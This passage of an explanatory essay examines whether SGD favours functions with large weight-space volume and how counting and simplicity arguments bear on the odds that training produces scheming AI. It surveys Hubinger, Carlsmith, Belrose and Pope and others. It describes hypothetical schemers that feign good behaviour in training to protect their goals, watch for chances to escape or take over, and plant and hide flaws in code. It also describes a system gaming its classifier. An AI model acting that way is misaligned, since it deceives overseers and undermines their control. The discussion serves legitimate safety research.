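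For these reasons, Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior. They find it more reasonable to make the weaker claim that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, while the distribution within each region can differ from the posterior.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* gives reasons to doubt the weaker version too. In its experiments with one or two weights, some points on the loss surface are flatter than others. Singular learning theory predicts that with enough data the posterior will concentrate at the flattest point. SGD reached that point in some cases and got stuck in others.

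Two small models show why. Each has two weights and learns to output zero from noisy labels. In the first, the output is w₁w₂x, so the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂² and is lowest on the cross where w₁ or w₂ is zero.

1. Start on the arm where w₁ = 0 and w₂ is large.
2. The noise in a batch of labels pushes w₁ slightly away from zero.
3. The loss now has a slope in w₂ that moves w₂ towards zero, while w₁ returns towards its arm.
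4. Repeating this takes the weights in a zigzag to the centre of the cross, where the posterior also concentrates.

In the second model, the output is w₁²w₂²x. Its loss is lowest on the same cross, and the posterior again favours the centre. But on the arms, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is zero. The gradient is therefore zero for every batch, even with noisy labels, so SGD stays at the point where it first reaches an arm.

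*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports experiments that followed the same pattern. Where a valley still had one curved direction, SGD moved along the valley to its flattest point. Where the valley was flat in both directions, SGD stayed at a constant distance from that point, even though no barrier blocked the path. These landscapes are far simpler than a neural network's, according to the post, but the mechanism can operate even when the flattest point is easy to reach.

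The learning rate, or step size, can also determine the outcome. In another of the post's landscapes, a barrier separates a sharp minimum from a flat one. When the learning rate was above a threshold and the sharp minimum was sharp enough, all the runs eventually left it. The batch size and the height of the barrier had smaller effects. When both minima were flat but one was flatter, no run crossed between them.

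Training with very small steps can miss functions in larger networks too. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD on MNIST with a theoretical limit of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. The functions found in this limit accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues suspect the step size is responsible, but the networks also differed in width.

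Adaptive methods such as Adam and Adagrad adjust the step size for each weight, which Scherlis and Belrose suggest may weaken the influence of volume. Natural gradient descent, the extreme case, chooses steps by how much they change the function rather than the weights. This partly undoes the advantage of functions with many implementations, and could explain why adaptive methods often generalise worse than SGD. In Mingard and colleagues' MNIST test, however, Adagrad had an average error of 1.53%, lower than SGD's 1.88%, though Adagrad also trained longer after fitting the data.

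*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) studies networks with discrete weights that correspond to Boolean formulas of a standard form, such as "(A and B) or (not C)". Random weights already favour short formulas. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, adds a further penalty on formula length, because the smallest weights that can compute a function correspond to its shortest formula. It also improved generalisation considerably.

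According to the same thesis, SGD approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks but departs from it when feature learning begins, that is, when the hidden layers change substantially to suit the task. The close match on MNIST came from wide networks, where theory gives the most reason to expect one.

### How large the tested networks are

The experiments that sample most directly use the smallest training sets. Studies of larger networks rely on approximations or don't compare training with random sampling.

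| Study | Number of weights | Training data | Comparison of training with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | over 10,000 | 2 to 32 images | direct guess and check |
| Pakman and colleagues | 76,000 to 152,000, with two values each | 30 to 600 images | estimated number of settings |
| Mingard and colleagues, MNIST test | about 1.9 million | 10,000 images | infinite-width approximation |
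| Scherlis and Belrose, image classifier | 3.4 million | CIFAR-10 images | none; volume around each network |
| Scherlis and Belrose, Pythia 31M | about 31 million | text | none; volume around the network |

Pythia 31M is more than a thousand times smaller than leading language models. Its volume fell steadily during training, as expected if it was learning more complex behaviour, but this does not show whether volume influenced which behaviour it learned. The random transformers in *Neural Redshift* provide evidence only about the prior. None of these studies measured whether a transformer's training favours the functions with the most implementations.

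## The counting argument for scheming and what it counts

Experiments on volume compare functions that researchers can test directly, such as ways of labelling held-out images. The counting argument in AI safety is similar but concerns goals. Many goals would lead a capable model to behave well in training, and its developers intended only one or a few of them. If training picks among these goals more or less at random, it will probably produce one that nobody intended. The strength of this argument depends on whether one counts goals, functions or settings of the weights.

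### Three ways to follow the Bible

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger assumes that training is thorough enough to expose any misunderstanding. A model can then score perfectly only if it knows exactly what its developers want. Hubinger describes three kinds of model that would manage this, by analogy with three people who follow the Bible:

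- Christ follows it because he wants the same things as God. The corresponding model has the intended goal built in.
- Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. The corresponding model's goal is to find out what its developers want and do it.
- Pascal follows it because he fears the consequences of not doing so. The corresponding model has some other long-term goal, and behaves well so that training won't change it. This is the scheming model.

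Hubinger counts essentially one Christ. He counts several Luthers, because a model can look for its instructions in several equivalent places, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal. He infers that it probably takes fewer bits to pick out a Pascal than either of the others. He offers this only as a first pass, and then compares the simplest goal of each kind. He also sees one disadvantage for Pascals, which need extra computation to work out that good behaviour serves their goal.

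The count matters only if the result of training depends little on the path it takes. Hubinger leans slightly towards thinking that it does, partly because Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random sampling tend to produce the same functions. He doesn't know how large the advantage of scheming models is. A modest change to training might reverse an advantage of 10 bits, or about a thousand to one, but developers might have to redesign training altogether if it is 10,000 bits.

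### A strict version and a hazy one

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument at greater length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects during an episode, the stretch of time over which training rewards its actions. A model that scores highly might want gold coins during the episode, or it might want the reward itself. If every gold object in training is a coin, it might instead want gold objects in general. Or it might be a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and collects coins now to gain power later.

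The first three possibilities allow only a narrow range of goals. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. Carlsmith assumes here that scheming would serve such goals, but he considers this uncertain, because training might alter the schemer's goal even if it schemes, or the chance to gain power might never come.

What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument is that more schemers than non-schemers score highly, so, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer. This assumes that every individual model is equally likely, which Carlsmith doubts because the kinds of model differ in ways that may matter to training.

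He compares the problem to guessing where Bob ate. If a city has only Chinese and Mexican restaurants, with ten Chinese for every Mexican one, giving each restaurant the same probability makes it 91% likely that Bob ate Chinese food. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, so someone who doesn't know his tastes might reasonably give each cuisine 50%.

The hazy counting argument makes a weaker claim. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer with a high score, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it. Carlsmith calls this version unprincipled, but it is the one that persuades him. The number of goals still has some influence. He would give less weight to the idea that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since only one particular goal would have that effect.

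Training might not produce a schemer even if schemers vastly outnumber other models. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can halve the number of candidates. A hundred steps would then be enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run might have a million. But the steps help only if they favour non-schemers. Under guess and check, a million examples on which both kinds of model behave identically would leave the ratio unchanged. Carlsmith mainly hopes that training will select against schemers because of the extra reasoning they have to do.

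He also uses the number of goals in an argument about the path of training. Suppose a model already understands how its training works, but its goal doesn't yet earn the maximum reward. Gradient descent might move it to the nearest goal that does. If far more of those goals are schemer-like than not, the nearest one is probably schemer-like. Similarly, if there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of you, the nearest is probably Chinese. This could fail if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood. Schemer-like goals could be clustered in the same way, because they may all require the same difficult change, such as making a model care about what happens after the episode. Earlier training will also have moved the model towards goals that earn reward directly, so some of those may be closer.

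### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which applies the argument to overfitting, where a network fits its training data but fails on new inputs. In practice, networks usually generalise, but by the argument's reasoning training should usually produce a network that overfits. More functions overfit than generalise, because generalising requires a fairly specific function and overfitting allows almost any behaviour on inputs the network hasn't seen.

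Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training set. They report that the share of these with more than 50% accuracy on new problems was too small for standard software to calculate, but it can be estimated using logarithms. A function chosen at random gets each new answer right with probability 1/19,999, so the chance that it gets at least half of them right is roughly one in 10^185,000,000, yet the trained network did generalise to new problems.

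Belrose and Pope point out that wider networks usually generalise better, given suitable training settings. Counting functions suggests the opposite, because larger networks can compute more functions. Networks can still overfit. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a penalty for doing well on held-out images, and found networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Many of these networks were close in weight space to the ones that ordinary training found. This shows that bad solutions exist nearby, but it doesn't show how much volume they occupy.

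Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome the same probability without a reason to favour some. They argue that the rule works for dice only because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners, which they almost never do. The rule also gives every event a probability of 50% if we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't". They reject the rule because its answer depends on how one divides the outcomes.

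The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests spreading probability evenly only over whatever explains everything else. This restriction could save the argument for scheming, even though the argument for overfitting failed, if a model had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour. One could then spread probability evenly over goals without doing the same for behaviours. Belrose and Pope reply that a model learns many habits suited to particular situations, and that a goal is only a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour.

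They add that a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue that objective overall. In their example, a hospital system generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They see no reason to expect it to choose a plan to hack the classifier's server.

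Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails for the same reason. Networks also seemed to have many ways to overfit, and that intuition was a poor guide. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at about 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument does not by itself justify a figure that low, because removing one reason to expect scheming isn't evidence that it won't happen.

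### Functions or implementations?

Hubinger replied that the argument about overfitting had counted the wrong things, and that the count should include every implementation. Suppose the training data are points along a straight line. Many programs produce the line, because one can take the shortest and add any number of comments or meaningless bits. It is therefore a mistake to count only one way to learn the line but many ways to memorise the points and do something else elsewhere.

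In the language of 100-bit strings with an END marker, suppose there are 128 possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and the training data covers the 64 whose first bit is 0. A 20-bit rule labels all 128 correctly. In total, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data, one for each way of labelling the other 64 inputs. Only about one in 220 billion of these functions labels at least 90% of the unseen inputs correctly.

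A program that overfits can use the same rule on the training inputs and a list of 64 arbitrary labels on the others. Suppose it needs 10 bits to switch between the two, for a total of 20 + 10 + 64 = 94 bits. (This ignores lists that happen to contain END.)

| | Rule on every input | Rule on training inputs, list on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | about 2⁶⁴ |
| Bits needed for each | 20 | 94 |
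| 100-bit strings for each | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁶ |
| Total strings | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁷⁰ |

The overfitting functions outnumber the correct one by 2⁶⁴ to 1, but the strings that implement the correct function outnumber all the other strings in the table by 1,024 to 1. On average, a string drawn at random from these two groups labels 99.95% of the unseen inputs correctly, while a function drawn at random labels 50% correctly.

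The freedom to choose 64 labels gives the second group no advantage. It multiplies the number of functions by 2⁶⁴, but each function needs 64 more bits, so the two effects cancel. The second group is still at a disadvantage because its functions also need 10 bits for the switch. The table leaves out other short rules that fit the training data, and including them could reduce the correct rule's share.

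Counting implementations doesn't always favour generalisation. Suppose every program in another language is just a list of 128 labels. Each function then has exactly one program, and a random program that fits the training data does no better than chance on the other inputs. Whether counting favours generalisation depends on how implementations map to functions. For neural networks, the map often does favour it, as Pakman and colleagues showed with random networks.

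### Did the published arguments count weights?

*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, quotes a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay that is closer to Hubinger's objection than the published version is. In the draft, they concluded that both counting arguments counted the wrong things. In the published version, they instead faulted the arguments for relying on the principle of indifference.

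Turner agrees that a count of functions provides almost no evidence about scheming. A better argument would have to estimate how much of the weight space leads to scheming, accounting for the network's internal symmetries. Turner considers this much harder, and thinks anyone who could do it would probably also make major contributions to the theory of why networks generalise.

Hubinger said that his arguments had always concerned implementations. Turner doubted this, because Hubinger also agreed that nobody understands the weight space well enough to count them. Turner pointed out that the phrase "only one" Christ makes little sense for weights, because of the symmetries in weight space. Hubinger answered that the phrase came from a high-level talk, that he had usually been thinking of programs as bit strings, and that he would prefer whichever analysable prior most closely resembles deep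 learning. Turner thinks a count based on Solomonoff's prior would be even less relevant than a count of functions, which at least concerns what networks can compute.

The talk contains some support for each side. Hubinger speaks of the number of bits needed to specify a model, which suggests he is counting implementations. But when someone asked whether "model space" meant weights or functions, he answered that he usually meant one or the other, and that the match between them was close to one-to-one. If it were, counting functions would be nearly as good as counting weights, but in small programming languages and networks the match is very far from one-to-one. Hubinger doesn't estimate in the talk how many weight settings lead to each kind of goal.

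Belrose thought the argument was most naturally read as a count of functions, grouped by goal, and considered the versions about weights or programs weaker. She also objected to calling those versions counting arguments. In her view, a network's possible settings should be weighted by the distribution from which its starting weights are drawn. That distribution is a fact about the training process, so using it requires no principle of indifference.

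Turner's conclusion applies only to models trained mainly to predict text and then adjusted lightly with human feedback. When a commenter asked about models trained for a very long time to achieve outcomes in rich environments, Turner agreed that such training could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith accepts that the hazy argument would once have given overfitting a substantial probability. He thinks this would have been reasonable before anyone knew how networks behaved, because uncertain people often give weight to things that turn out to be false. He returns to the example of Bob to show why one failure needn't discredit the approach. Bob's city has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and Bob went golfing. The city also has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one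 Indian one. Carlsmith doubts that Bob's choice of golf should much change our guess about where he ate.

Bob's tastes in leisure and food could be unrelated, but in a network the same parameter-function map determines how many implementations each function has, whether the functions differ in how they label images or in which goals they pursue. Counting the functions that overfit failed because it ignored these numbers. Counting goals ignores them too, so it deserves less trust, although the earlier failure doesn't show which goals have more implementations.

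Carlsmith considers a stronger use of the evidence. The absence of overfitting may show that training prefers functions with a particular property, which schemers may lack. Someone would have to identify that property. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but some people argue that schemers can have simpler goals. A preference for consistent behaviour might not exclude schemers either, because a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards.

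Carlsmith also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a town's thousand residents committed a murder, most people would start by giving each resident a similar, small probability of guilt, although nobody designed the town to behave like a fair die. Carlsmith thinks Belrose and Pope need to explain such cases in a way that also shows why similar reasoning shouldn't apply to schemers.

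Carlsmith would give direct evidence about training more weight than this philosophical dispute, and if that evidence is strong, he is happy to focus less on the counting argument. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. They also argue that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. But the preference for slowly changing functions varies with the architecture, and none of this evidence comes from measuring how frequent different goals are.

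### What overfitting leaves open about goals

The two counts fit into one formula. Let N₁ be the number of scheming functions that fit the training data S, and let p₁ be their average induced prior. Let N₀ and p₀ be the same quantities for functions that fit without scheming. Under guess and check,

P(scheming | S) / P(not scheming | S) = (N₁ / N₀) × (p₁ / p₀).

Counting functions gives only the first ratio. In the example with lists of labels, that ratio is 2⁶⁴ in favour of overfitting, but the second is 2⁻⁷⁴, so their product is 2⁻¹⁰. Nobody has measured either ratio for scheming. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming functions for each non-scheming one, the odds would favour non-scheming only if a scheming function were, on average, less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times as likely as a non-scheming one.

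A network that overfits makes mistakes on new inputs of the same kind as its training examples, so researchers can detect overfitting by testing the network on examples held back from training. A schemer would do well on those examples too, for the same reason it did well in training. The fact that networks generalise is therefore strong evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't directly favour well-meaning models over schemers. The same is true of theorems that limit a random network's error on inputs from the training distribution.

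In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes counting and simplicity as two aspects of the same thing. A program could contain the words "the goal is" and then read its goal from whatever bits are in memory. Those bits determine what the program eventually pursues, but if every goal leads it to behave well in training, the training data don't constrain them.

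The number of goals then cancels against the bits needed to specify each one, as the number of lists did. The outcome depends on how many bits it takes to make a model behave well in training whatever its goal, compared with the bits needed to give it the intended goal. Byrnes thinks the good behavior takes few extra bits in a very capable model, which has to be good at long-term planning anyway. In a weak model, the planning itself could take more bits than the intended goal.

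### How much work does counting do?

The argument was still used in 2025. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes the question of why an AI would pursue anything other than what its developers trained it to pursue. The answer begins, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay objected that this proves too much. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough for the agent to learn to collect it, even though countless strange strategies would also have fitted those episodes. Byrnes replied that this agent was far too simple to scheme. A capable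 schemer would collect the coin wherever the trainers put it, so moving the coin could not rule out other goals.

Others in the discussion defended a count that weights each goal by how likely training is to produce it. One of them expected unintended goals to have most of the probability under any reasonable weighting. The reviewer asked what counting adds if the weights determine the result. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all possible values for its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The reviewer also asked why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training, which do exist.

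A debate in May 2026 centered on Bertrand's paradox, one of the problems with indifference that Belrose and Pope had cited. The paradox concerns the probability that a randomly chosen chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle.

- If one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to it, the probability is 1/2.
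- If one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

The critic who raised the paradox argued that goals are like one of these descriptions of a chord. A probability spread evenly over goals may not be even over the things that training changes. The critic still allowed that counting arguments provide some evidence, but said they provide less the further they are from how developers train a system.

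One defender answered that almost any reasonable choice would leave friendly goals with a tiny share. The defender expected that, among all the weight settings that make an enormous transformer a superintelligence, only a vanishingly small fraction would make it a friendly one.

Counting weights in a particular network removes much of the ambiguity in Bertrand's paradox, because developers choose the distribution of the starting weights. But the fraction in the defender's example was a guess and left out the requirement that the network also perform well in a particular course of training. The critic made a similar point about DNA. Of all the sequences that would produce a creature as intelligent as a mouse, very few might produce one with legs. Evolution produced legged animals anyway because selection favoured legs. The critic argued that nobody yet knows how hard it is to make training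 favour friendly goals in the same way.

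## Simplicity arguments about goals, recomputed with redundancy

Nobody can count the weight settings that lead a large network to each possible goal, so simplicity arguments estimate the odds of each goal from how much information each kind of model has to store. Redundancy affects this estimate because a part of the model that can vary without affecting training takes few bits or none to specify.

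### What each kind of model has to store

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger pictures a model as three parts: a world model that holds its knowledge, an optimisation procedure that finds ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. He doesn't expect real networks to divide this neatly. All the models he compares need about the same knowledge and planning ability to score perfectly, so only their goals differ in complexity.

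- The internally aligned model (Christ in his Bible analogy) stores the intended goal in full, so its cost grows with the complexity of what the developers want.
- The corrigibly aligned model (Luther) stores a pointer, such as "whatever this person asks for". A short pointer may pick out the wrong thing. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but it will follow a human if the human is there first.
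- The deceptively aligned model (Pascal) can store any long-term goal. Its cost doesn't depend on what the developers want, so Hubinger expects it to be the simplest once the intended goal is complex enough.

A schemer also needs information about what the developers want to behave well in training. Hubinger argues that it infers this as it runs. On this view, the result appears in its activations, the temporary values that a network computes for each input, so scheming takes extra computing time but no extra room in the weights.

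Carlsmith doubts that scheming requires only extra time. A schemer has to reason about why doing well in training serves its goal and about when to stop cooperating, and this reasoning may need parameters of its own.

### The odds under a program-length prior

Suppose the parts that all models share cost c bits. A model with the intended goal needs another k bits. A schemer needs s bits of extra machinery plus a description of its goal, which takes ℓ(g) bits for a goal g. If any goal will do, the odds of scheming against the intended goal are

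(the sum of 2^(−c−s−ℓ(g)) over all goals g) / 2^(−c−k) = 2^(k−s) × (the sum of 2^(−ℓ(g)) over all goals g).

If no goal's description is the beginning of another's, the terms of the last sum add up to at most 1, as they do for programs on a prefix-free machine. The odds of scheming are therefore at most 2^(k−s).

| Goals available to schemers | Sum over goals | Odds of scheming if k = 40, s = 30 | Odds of scheming if k = 20, s = 30 |
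|---|---|---|---|
| One goal of 5 bits | 1/32 | 32 to 1 | 1 to 32,768 |
| 1,024 goals of 20 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 |
| All 20-bit goals, about a million | 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |
| All 100-bit goals, about 10³⁰ | 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |

Increasing the number of goals from a million to 10³⁰ doesn't change their total weight, because each goal then takes another 80 bits to specify. A single short goal can also outweigh a thousand longer ones. Once the weights sum to 1, only the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal and the scheming machinery matters.

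Hubinger lets the simplest member of each class stand for the whole class, and the calculation also shows how large an error this could cause. If the simplest scheming goal takes 5 bits to specify, including all the other scheming goals can raise the odds of scheming by a factor of at most 32, but if it takes 20 bits, the factor could be about a million.

For the bound to hold, s has to cover every way of building the machinery. If there are 1,024 equally long ways, together they count as 10 bits shorter than any one of them. Similarly, eight equivalent 28-bit pointers together count as 25 bits. Suppose a model can use such pointers, with k = 40 and s = 30. Scheming is then up to 1,024 times as likely as having the intended goal built in, but non-scheming models as a whole are still at least 32 times as likely as schemers, because the pointers together count as only 25 bits.

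The bound rests on several assumptions:

- A model's goal and its machinery are separate parts whose costs add up.
- All the models behave identically in training, so the data don't change the odds.
- Every kind of model pays the same price for its knowledge and planning.
- Running time is free, and the path of training doesn't matter.

It also assumes that every goal would lead to scheming. If the goals that would do so have only a quarter of the total probability, the maximum falls by two bits.

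In this model, k − s is the number of bits by which developers are what Hubinger calls "underwater". In a comment on his talk, he said he would be surprised if the gap were as small as one or two bits in either direction for almost any training setup. He also estimated that training a model to show no deception in its written reasoning would gain developers only about two bits, because it would exclude the schemers that reveal themselves, but the next simplest schemers would need only slightly more bits to specify. Two bits cut the odds by a factor of four, which makes little difference if they start at 1,024 to 1.

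### How much does it cost to point at a goal?

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". One is the length of the code if the network's algorithm were written in a language such as Python. Another is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. He warns against using "simpler" to mean just "more probable to begin with", because the argument for scheming would then assume its conclusion.

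Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save by supposing that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty". That is at most a million parameters per concept, or one millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to look honest. The relevant quantity is the number of extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal.

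Carlsmith finds it plausible that a model needs very few extra parameters to pursue a concept it already understands, and that the number doesn't depend much on the concept. In his example, wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may take more parameters to represent than pleasure. But if a model already understands both, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters.

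One way to make the pointer's length depend on the concept is to number the concepts, with simpler ones first, and use the number as the pointer. If the intended goal is number 12,634 and some goal that leads to scheming is among the first 100, the pointer to the intended goal takes 14 binary digits and the schemer's takes at most 7. Carlsmith doesn't rely heavily on this picture, but he uses a list of 2⁵⁰ concepts to put a rough limit on how many parameters a schemer could save. An efficient numbering needs at most 50 bits per concept on average, so if the intended goal has an average pointer and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters out of a trillion.

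Fifty parameters are a negligible share of the network, but under a program-length prior, 50 bits correspond to odds of about a quadrillion to one. Which measure is right depends on why simplicity matters. In the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, saved parameters can be used to get more reward elsewhere in the network, so their share of the network matters. Under guess and check, each bit that a model doesn't have to fix doubles its probability, however large the rest of the model is.

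A schemer doesn't need a simpler goal to have this advantage. Suppose each of the 2⁵⁰ concepts has a 50-bit number, so all goals are equally simple, and half of them would lead a capable model to scheme. Only one number gives the intended goal, while 2⁴⁹ give a schemer. Even if schemers need 30 extra bits for machinery, they are still 2¹⁹, or about half a million, times as likely. The advantage comes from the number of goals that lead to scheming, so comparing only the simplest goal of each kind would miss it.

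The result depends heavily on whether schemers need the same pointer. A reader of Hubinger's talk argued that they do. To score well, a schemer must find the training objective in its world model and then plan to achieve it. A model with the intended goal could use the same pointer directly. If the pointer takes 20 bits and the rest of the scheming machinery takes 10, then k is 20 and s is 30, so scheming is at most 1/1,024 as likely as having the intended goal. On this account, scheming can never be favoured, because a schemer needs everything that the other model needs, plus its own machinery.

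Hubinger replies by distinguishing between weights and activations. If a general planner can work out what training rewards whenever it needs to, the schemer stores no pointer, and s could be much smaller than k. A participant in the discussion who had pressed the objection later accepted his position for the case where only simplicity matters. They disagree about how much of a schemer's good behaviour follows from general planning ability without further specification. No experiment has measured this in a large network.

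The intended goal can also be simple. Carlsmith points out that developers might be training a model only to collect gold coins during an episode, and that Hubinger has elsewhere described predicting the next word as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Hubinger's rough estimates of the chance that training would produce scheming models reflect this. He gave 80% if the first route to transformative AI is reinforcement learning in complex environments, and 30% if it is GPT-style language modelling, but asked readers not to take the figures too seriously.

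### Goals that training leaves free

Hubinger also gives a version of the argument that depends on the path of training. A network first picks up rough goals, such as heading right in the coin game, and later learns how its training works. If gradient descent then makes a rough goal long-term, the network scores well at once, because it starts doing whatever training rewards. It would then score equally well whether it wanted gold coins, stamps or paperclips. Hubinger concludes that gradient descent no longer changes the goal, except through regularisation such as weight decay.

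Hubinger does not mention volume in the talk, but his conclusion has a consequence for it. If changing the goal never affects training, the weights that encode the goal are free during training, like the incoming weights of a spare unit, so they should add volume to the region of schemers. This is an inference from his argument and from how volume works, and nobody has tested it. The goal weights differ from truly unused weights, because changing them could completely alter what the model does after training.

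In a network whose weights take four values, leaving 20 goal weights free saves 40 bits. With continuous weights, the saving grows with the amount of data. Under the free energy formula, a weight that the data pin down in the ordinary way takes about 10 bits at a million examples, so 20 free weights save about 200 bits. Weights in the scheming machinery take the same number of bits if training pins them down. Suppose the machinery needs 30 such weights. At a million examples, schemers then gain about 100 bits if the intended goal needs 40 and lose about 100 if it needs 20. More data would enlarge either advantage, as it does for any two regions with equal losses and different learning coefficients.

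The inference fails to the extent that differences in goals affect behaviour. Carlsmith gives a possible example in which two people stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will eventually be paid and can then make paperclips. The first may well become the better bricklayer, since his tastes and habits all concern bricks. Carlsmith puts little weight on this, but even a small effect matters over many examples. If a goal raises the average loss by 0.00001, a Bayesian learner reduces its weight by a factor of about 22,000 over a million examples. If only 1/1,024 of schemers' goals, weighted by probability, affect behaviour little enough to survive, schemers lose 10 bits, which would cancel their whole advantage when k is 40 and s is 30.

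The goal may also share weights with other functions. Carlsmith suggests that when gradient descent turns a concept into a goal, it could reuse the parameters that represent the concept. A network with the goal of getting gold would then use the same weights to recognise gold, and the training data would constrain those weights. If 18 of the 20 goal weights are shared in this way, only two are free, and the saving at a million examples falls from about 200 bits to about 20.

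Regularisation limits the freedom too. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, but a goal with weights near zero may no longer motivate the model. The network's score would then fall, and gradient descent would move the weights away from zero again. Between those limits, the goal can drift. This is a problem for scheming, since a schemer behaves well to protect its goal. Carlsmith argues that a model may have no reason to start scheming if it expects training to gradually turn its goal into a simpler one. Hubinger suggested to him that the model might still behave well on the chance that its goal is already the one that training favours. Carlsmith was not convinced that this reasoning works for a model that can tell its goal is not the favoured one.

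These accounts predict different goals. If training selects very strongly for simplicity, Carlsmith expects it to produce the simplest possible long-term goal. That might be something like maximising hydrogen, even if training focused entirely on gold coins. He doubts this prediction. A prior that adds up all the goals instead gives a random goal, and each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its probability. In Hubinger's path-dependent version, the final goal is one left over from early training, such as gold.

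Redundancy can also work against schemers. Some of their machinery may never operate in training, particularly the part that acts on a real opportunity to take control. Suppose this part accounts for 15 of the 30 bits. Training doesn't constrain those bits, so scrambling them leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged. Only one in 32,768 settings of those bits gives a working schemer. The others behave well in training and then fail to act on an opportunity, or do something else. This too is an inference, and it assumes that the 15 bits serve no other purpose. A general planner that can recognise opportunities of every kind would need no separate machinery for opportunities to take control.

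Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) also argue, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, that a schemer that only ever has to earn reward in training may gradually lose its unused tendencies and end up simply seeking reward, because it would be simpler to drop the circuitry for situations that never arise in training. Carlsmith mentions another route to a similar result. If a schemer stores the conclusion "do well in training" to avoid deriving it each time, gradient descent might fix that conclusion in place and discard the goal that led to it.

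### Extra reasoning and running time

A program-length prior does not penalize a schemer for how long it reasons, but real networks have limited time for each answer. Carlsmith says a schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and to keep checking whether it can safely escape or take over. It may also try to undermine its developers in the meantime, for example by putting hidden flaws in code, and would then have to hide what it did.

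Checking whether an opportunity is real could be hard when developers set traps. Carlsmith compares a schemer's position with planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep offering fake opportunities. A schemer that checks too much neglects its work and loses reward, while one that waits too long may help its developers close off its chances. Checking is easier if the schemer is much more capable than the people watching it.

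Carlsmith's rough estimate assumes a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If the decision to behave well takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He had generously estimated that a complex goal would use 0.0001% of the parameters. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning uses a larger share of the network's resources than a simpler goal saves, but adds that both effects could be too small to matter. The estimate might not apply to a network that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its main task, or that stores its decision for reuse.

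These two percentages have no common unit. Levin's measure Kt provides one by adding the logarithm of running time to program length. Increasing the running time by 0.1% adds log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits, which is far less than one bit of goal description, so using Kt reverses Carlsmith's comparison. But under a hard limit on time, if a network already needs all its serial steps to do well on a task, a schemer that needs ten more can't do equally well, however much shorter its program is.

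Hubinger agrees that a preference for speed would count against scheming, but doubts that developers could apply a strong one without hurting performance. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models of different sizes on translation. Those just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new text, and larger ones did better. He takes this as evidence that choosing the model that uses the least computation leads to poor generalisation. However, the experiment varied the size of the models' internal representations, which affects how much they compute in parallel, whereas Carlsmith's estimate concerns how many steps they take in sequence.

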